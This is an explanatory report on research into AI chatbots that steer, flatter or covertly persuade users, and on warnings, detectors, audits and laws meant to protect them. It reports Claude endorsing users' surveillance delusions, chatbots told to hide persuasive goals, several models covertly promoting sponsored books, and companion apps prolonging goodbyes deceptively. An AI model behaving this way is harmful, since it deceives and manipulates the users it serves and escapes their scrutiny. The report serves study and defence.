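Severe potential to distort beliefs is rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rates also vary by subject. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. Since software accounts for about 40% of Claude's use, the overall figures understate the risk for someone who mostly discusses relationships.

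These are counts of conversations rather than people, and they depend on a model's judgement. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "severe" that should have been "moderate" would count as within one level. The signs of actual harm probably miss more cases than they include, because a user who regrets a message may never go back to tell Claude.

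Claude most often distorted beliefs by endorsing what the user already thought, especially about what was going on in another person's mind. It seldom invented the falsehoods itself. In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were secretly watching them, and offered glitches and coincidences as evidence. Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". An assistant can therefore strengthen a user's belief that they are being watched without watching them itself, and these users would have had no reason to suspect the assistant.

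When Claude took over decisions, it most often wrote complete scripts, such as what to text a romantic interest and how many hours to wait before sending it. Users asked what to say, accepted the answer and came back for the next instruction. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up control and Claude obliged. This fits the transcripts, but a developer still decides, through training, whether the assistant obliges or asks what the user wants to say.

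### Ratings before and after regret

To find out what users thought of such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation favourably.

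The ratings from before and after users suffered the consequences come from different conversations, so they don't show that the same people enjoyed these exchanges and later changed their minds. The signs used to identify distortion also account for much of the pattern. Regret was one of the main signs of a distorted action, and people who write "it wasn't me" about a text that Claude drafted are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The main sign of a distorted belief was that the user had accepted it, and somebody who thinks Claude has uncovered a conspiracy will naturally be grateful.

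The high ratings for conversations with only the potential for disempowerment don't have this problem, and they fit the earlier finding that people prefer flattering replies. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and selected the ones preferred by a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so the reward model did little to discourage the behaviour, though it was better than raw user approval.

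Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people complain about them less, so personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even if they had not become more common.

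### A chatbot with goals of its own

Feeling steered depends on noticing that the other party wants something. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day that had private goals. Twenty-two adults chatted with Day for about a month, and the researchers then showed them what it had been doing.

Before each session, one model read the person's entire chat history and wrote a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to them and a list of goals, such as exploring the roots of their guilt. A second model used these notes to write Day's messages. Day also followed one of two strategies, which the researchers switched on fixed dates. It either stayed on a topic and probed further, or acted "bored" and changed the subject.

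In interviews, half the participants said Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions. One felt dragged along at Day's pace. Day did have an agenda, but these participants tended to attribute it to curiosity or stubbornness, as they would with a person. Some participants who thought Day had learned to stop prying had only encountered the strategy that never pried.

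Twelve of the 22 acted on something Day suggested. One went to a bookshop with his girlfriend, and others paused mid-chat to meditate. A trip to a bookshop is harmless, and some people liked being led. One woman said that when she complained, ChatGPT agreed with her and she kept spiralling, whereas Day changed the subject and redirected her thoughts.

When the researchers revealed the profiles and goals, all 22 participants saw their conversations differently, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. One decided that Day had been "the mastermind". Another compared the discovery to learning how a vacuum cleaner works, which nobody needs to know to clean a floor. A third would rather not have known, because he expected to spend future chats looking for attempts to draw him in. About half wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day not to probe when they were tired.

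The study is small, and many participants were students or worked in technology. More importantly, every participant talked to a chatbot with hidden goals. Without a comparison group whose chatbot had none, nobody can tell how much of the sense of an agenda came from the agenda itself. A chatbot that asks many questions just because of its training might give the same impression.

### Check-ins that people agreed to

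In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) built PITCH, a planning coach that messaged its users first, whereas Day's users had to open the app. For 14 days, PITCH messaged 12 graduate students every morning to ask what they planned to do and every evening to ask how it had gone, which produced 336 conversations. The evening message quoted the plan back to them. For example, it would ask someone who had meant to work on a literature review whether the main paragraph was finished.

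PITCH steered the students openly. They knew what it was for, and it held them to intentions they had stated themselves that morning. They adopted suggestions that seemed useful, negotiated over others, corrected PITCH's false assumptions, and sometimes stopped cooperating. Most of the trouble came from clumsiness, such as when PITCH stuck rigidly to its script, moved on too early or promised things it couldn't do.

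The students may have found it easy to push back partly because they could judge better than PITCH whether they had time for another paragraph. The experienced investors likewise had more knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's case. An agent that texts about a medicine or a loan would often have more information than its user, who would find its mistakes harder to spot.

### Comparing the feeling with the fact

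Judging whether someone's sense of being steered is accurate requires knowing both what the system was doing and what the person would otherwise have chosen. Experiments can establish how a group would otherwise have chosen, but not how a particular person would have, because some people make a harmful choice even after talking to a neutral assistant.

The table therefore places groups rather than individuals. No study has confirmed a case of people feeling steered by an assistant that was not steering them. Such cases surely exist, since Muse gave a Meta employee alarming bank balances it had made up, although that incident concerned being watched rather than steered. Researchers could look for them by giving some people a version of Day without goals and asking them whether it had an agenda.

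| | People feel steered | People don't feel steered |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant steers them** | Investors who heard tailored arguments changed their rankings more often and said that the AI had influenced them more. | When an assistant secretly promoted a bad product, most people switched to a harmful option, but only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. |
| **The assistant doesn't steer them** | No confirmed case. | In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the control group's assistant had no private instruction, and its users suspected persuasion slightly less than the covert group did. |

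## What protects users, and how well it works

Most people who talked to an assistant that secretly promoted a bad product gave no sign of noticing, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the simplest notice, that the user is talking to an AI, which does very little because users already know it. Notices about the assistant's goal can do more, though some also make people resist good advice.

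### Saying "this is an AI"

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults in the week before the requirement took effect. Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign and had instructions to hide its persuasive goal. About a third saw no notice, a third saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

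People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and people who saw only the label moved 13.1. Afterwards, 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. But at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result for written messages. Policy messages shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the shift did not differ significantly whether the messages were labelled as an AI's, labelled as a human expert's, or unlabelled.

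A label identifying an AI could still matter where the AI might pass for a person, as GPT-4.5 did in the Turing test. It is of little use to someone who has just opened ChatGPT, because they already know they are talking to an AI.

### Revealing that a message is personalised

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested a warning about personalisation on 1,767 people in three studies. They showed each person political advertisements, some of which matched the person's level of openness to new experiences. Half of the matching advertisements had a pop-up warning that the text seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". People rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive than the others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. The studies were large enough to detect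 a 5% reduction, but they measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether anyone changed their mind.

The pop-up failed even though the researchers also gave participants a reason for distrust by telling them about the dangers of such targeting. People may still welcome a message that suits them, just as they welcome a hotel recommendation that accounts for their dislike of heat.

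A personal agent on a watch or headset could also adapt to signals that its user never chose to send. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each argue four times with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the model received these readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adaptive one on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them, the gap was 0.33 points. But the study found no clear sign that disclosure changed how far their opinions moved.

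Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the lower ratings. The model also received extra instructions with the readings, and these alone may have made it more persuasive. 68% of its replies contained a question with sensing, compared with 92% without, so it had become more assertive. The experiment shows that a hidden change of approach can work, but it is weaker evidence on whether a pulse reading helps.

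### Revealing the assistant's aim

The third group in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr read which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to conceal its goal. Their views moved 6.3 points, half as far as those of the other participants. They also argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

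The notice contained three pieces of information, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. One was that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which would put many people off, but an honest campaign's notice wouldn't include that. People may also stop reading a notice they see every day. Companies would write their own notices, so regulators would need a way to check them.

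Revealing the chatbot's aim protected shoppers much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a book to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored. In the labelled version, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and then saw "Sponsored" beside those products.

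| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

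Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so persuasion added about 41 percentage points without labels and 36 with them. That difference could be due to chance. At the upper end of a rough 95% interval, labels would have reduced the effect by 12 or 13 points, less than a third of it.

One reason may be that the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so a reader who wanted a thriller lost nothing by choosing a promoted one, whereas someone who opposes a tax has a position to defend. Labels might help more if the promoted product were overpriced. But participants also hadn't fully taken in the labels. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by 5 percentage points in the labelled group, about as much as in the other two persuasion groups.

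Accurate arguments seem to lose less of their persuasive effect when the AI announces its aim. In *Just the Facts*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points after an ordinary conversation and by 9.1 when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The true loss could easily be a third of the effect but is unlikely to be more than half.

### Warnings before the conversation

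A notice about a particular chatbot requires its operator's cooperation, but a school or newspaper could teach people about chatbots in general. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a lesson of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans. It explained that language models make unintentional mistakes, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. Participants then discussed either housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Both models had instructions to shift participants' views.

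The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The AI mostly argued against people's initial position, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice. No warning could prevent that drift, so the warning may have reduced the AI's own influence by more than 48%.

Some participants also learned which side the AI would take, but this added no measurable protection. Trust in AI in general fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could be chance. The warning therefore didn't seem to make people distrust chatbots overall, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it made them resist accurate corrections of factual mistakes.

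*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a different warning does have this drawback. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed not to make anything up, argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

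Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of participants who gave up the belief entirely dropped from 34% to 22%. Warned participants wrote more and argued harder, but they were arguing against good evidence.

Democrats read about Altman's $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donations to Democrats. Both accounts were true, so a politician who disliked what a chatbot said about trade deficits could use the same method to make supporters distrust it without lying.

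Another group in that experiment read a neutral note saying that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts and should be treated as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The note had no measurable effect. It resembles the lesson by Orchinik and Rand but leaves out the possibility that somebody told the AI to persuade. People seem to be warier of a motive to persuade than of honest error, which would also explain why the AI label alone failed.

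### Marking manipulation as it happens

Users can't tell from an advance warning which replies deserve suspicion. Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that marks such replies during the conversation, and tested it on 488 Americans. Each participant asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing money. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing risky investments, and could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

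About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants who clicked the reply saw the phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and an explanation of the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

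People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points. Users of DISARM also trusted the AI's intentions much less, but fewer than 5% of their messages challenged its motives, and about 40% showed no resistance at all.

The tags may account for only part of the effect, because the opening notice was itself a warning and Smith and colleagues did not test it alone. In other experiments, a few sentences of warning halved persuasion.

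A bigger obstacle is that DISARM didn't have to detect tactics. The AI planned each reply before writing it, including which tactic to use, and the interface read the plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its users wouldn't hand over such plans. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

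The experiment also can't show what false alarms would do, because every participant had a manipulative adviser. An interface that flagged every reply might have worked as well. In ordinary use, that interface would lead people to ignore good advice or the flags.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface with a working detector, shown as an animated dog that watched the conversation and warned of five patterns, including flattery and favouritism towards a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with an AI that had scripted opportunities to steer them. They followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations without help and 53.7% when warned at the moment of detection.

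When people had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. Explaining the patterns beforehand did not reliably reduce the rate either. With only about 30 people in each group, these comparisons are weak, but they don't support the idea that a more demanding warning protects better.

Participants could also flag suspicious replies themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery least (4% of the time) and followed it most (77%). So the dog's warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. People may simply have become more cautious. If so, they would have turned down some good suggestions too.

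### Requiring accurate arguments

Developers can also restrict the model, which requires no effort from users. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model could lie in one experiment, while in another the system prompt told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

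| | Free to lie | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after arguments for the theory (0–100) | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Belief after arguments against it | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Clearly false claims when arguing for it | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Clearly false claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed about three-fifths of the harmful effect and little, if any, of the helpful one. Unlike a warning about political bias, it works selectively against bad arguments. The participants came from separately recruited samples, but the difference is large. Later correction also helped. When GPT-4o rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, belief fell below its starting level.

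This safeguard has two gaps. An operator who wants to mislead people will leave the sentence out, so the developer would have to build the restriction into the model. A model can also mislead without making a false claim, as the heat-pump seller's assistant did by omitting two drawbacks. Accurate but selective arguments may account for some of the 4.6 points that remained.

### Inspecting and deleting memories

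Memory controls let users see and correct information that an assistant uses to tailor its replies. OpenAI lets users read and correct a summary of ChatGPT's memories, and European data protection law gives people rights to see, correct and erase their personal data.

Inferences are harder to control than stored facts. Suppose Alice asks an assistant for help with an email about sick leave, and it infers that she is under pressure at work. If she deletes that inference but the email stays in her chat history, where the assistant can still search it, the assistant can make the same inference again. A useful control would either delete the email as well or record that Alice rejected the inference. It would also have to show her every inference in use, whereas OpenAI's summary covers only highlights.

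An off switch must keep the information from reaching the model, not just stop the model from mentioning it. In the headset experiment, the model had instructions never to reveal that it was using the readings. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend a mode with no sensing and a way to inspect how the system adapted.

Such controls probably protect users' privacy better than they protect users from persuasion. In the British experiments, giving the AI a profile of the user made it little more persuasive on politics, but investors were more likely to change how they ranked three stocks when the AI had personal details about them. Someone about to invest might benefit from switching memory off first, though the assistant would also lose relevant facts, such as a coming retirement.

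### Comparing a chatbot's replies over time

An auditor can detect changes that a single user can't, such as a shift in an assistant's answer about a tax, by sending the same messages every week and comparing the replies. The study of companion apps' goodbyes also used scripted messages, but it tested the apps at only one point in time. Repeating it after each update would show whether an app had started trying harder to keep users from leaving.

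Even a restrained instruction would be fairly easy to catch if the auditor guessed the subject. In the basic-income experiment, the covert assistant raised its cause in about 11% of the conversations that offered an opening. If each test conversation has that chance independently, the probability of seeing at least one mention in *n* conversations is:

1 − (1 − 0.11)ⁿ

For 30 conversations, that is 97%. The auditor would then need to compare the result with earlier replies or another assistant's, since an honest model may also sometimes mention basic income.

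Personalised steering is harder to find. The model trained on simulated users' approval gave harmful advice only to a vulnerable 2% of them. An auditor who tested 100 randomly chosen user profiles would have a 13% chance of missing this group entirely, and would otherwise expect only about two bad results. Test accounts also lack a real user's years of memories and email. Real users could fill that gap by donating their conversations, though they would give up some privacy. A provider could also let auditors inspect its system prompts.

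### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act goes further than requiring notices. Since February 2025, it has banned some manipulative AI outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its main ban on manipulation applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
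2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, also with a threshold of significant harm.

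The most effective farewell line from the companion apps was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". If no further message follows, the line is deceptive. It is less clearly purposeful if training produced it by accident, though the Act's preamble says that a provider need not intend the harm. It is doubtful that the line meets the second condition, because users know they can leave and the line only makes them curious. The third condition is easier to meet, because people stayed longer on average than after a neutral goodbye, so some must have stayed when they would otherwise have left.

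The fourth condition is almost certainly not met, because an extra 82 seconds of chat is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show something worse, such as a user losing hours of sleep every night because the app keeps prolonging the conversation. If that user were a lonely 13-year-old, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might be easier to apply. The Act therefore does little about the kind of pressure the audit of companion apps found, which is small but affects millions of people.

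Lawmakers in nearly every American state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, and most focus on transparency, Karpas reports. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a long session. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar reminder for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which may well matter more than the reminders. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users don't know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing doesn't stop them from responding to it socially. The experiments with AI labels are consistent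 with this.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the company behind Character.ai, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement, with a focus on children. The FTC uses such orders to gather information, without alleging that the companies broke the law.

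In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would require emotional companions to offer an easy way to exit and forbid them to obstruct users who want to leave. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A character that grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" would violate the ban on obstruction, even without proof of harm. It would be less clear whether a character that promises one more thing as the user leaves is obstructing them.

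### What companies' own rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI each have written rules for how their models should behave in any conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says it should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable telling them about, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from steering users towards the models' own agenda, including through selective emphasis.

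Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets a threshold for models that could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm on a large scale, and calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. A chatbot that acts hurt when a user says goodbye would fall far below that threshold.

The rules of all three companies are hard to reconcile with what their models did in the bookshop experiment. Salvi and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, and told some of them to promote the sponsored books without letting the customer notice. The models steered customers successfully, and no model differed reliably from the others. A business may reasonably want its assistant to recommend its own goods, but that doesn't justify hiding the promotion from the customer. Claude could hardly have passed Anthropic's test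 of whether it would be comfortable disclosing its influence.

Developers can make a model refuse requests they consider serious enough. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o, even with its normal safeguards, tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, whereas GPT-5.2 almost always refused. But GPT-5.2 also sold books covertly. Its safeguards seem to depend more on the subject of the persuasion than on the method.

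These experiments measure how models respond to an operator's instructions, not how often they manipulate users without being told to. Google DeepMind's own study comes closer to measuring that. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used cues such as guilt and false urgency even when told not to deceive, but it still had instructions to persuade. To test unprompted manipulation, researchers would have to look for the same cues in ordinary conversations where nobody told the model to argue for a position.

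### Whether strict rules would block helpful encouragement

Opponents of tight rules can point to people who benefit from persuasion. Conversations with an AI have led some people to drop conspiracy theories and others to give more to Save the Children. Someone who wants to stop smoking may ask an assistant to be stern, and a rule against emotional pressure could forbid it to comply. To be safe, a developer that faces a fine of 7% of turnover might remove all warmth and urging from its assistant. Warnings can also have drawbacks. Those about political bias reduced the effect of accurate economic arguments by more than a quarter.

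But little of this encouragement depends on concealment. The students who used the planning coach knew it would hold them to their plans. Debunking still worked when the AI announced its purpose, and the policy chatbot kept half of its influence after people had read its instructions. A rule could therefore require an assistant to disclose whom it works for, tell the truth and let people leave, without mentioning emotion. The smoker's stern assistant would satisfy that rule, as would one that reminds someone to take a blood pressure tablet.

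Some useful steering works partly because the user doesn't expect it. The companion with private goals changed the subject when one woman was spiralling, and she preferred this to ChatGPT's agreement. If it had announced "I am now going to distract you", the distraction might have failed. Users could give permission in advance, for example through a setting that lets the assistant change the subject when a conversation goes in circles. They would then know that this might happen, though not when, and could switch the setting off on days when they wanted to stay with a subject.
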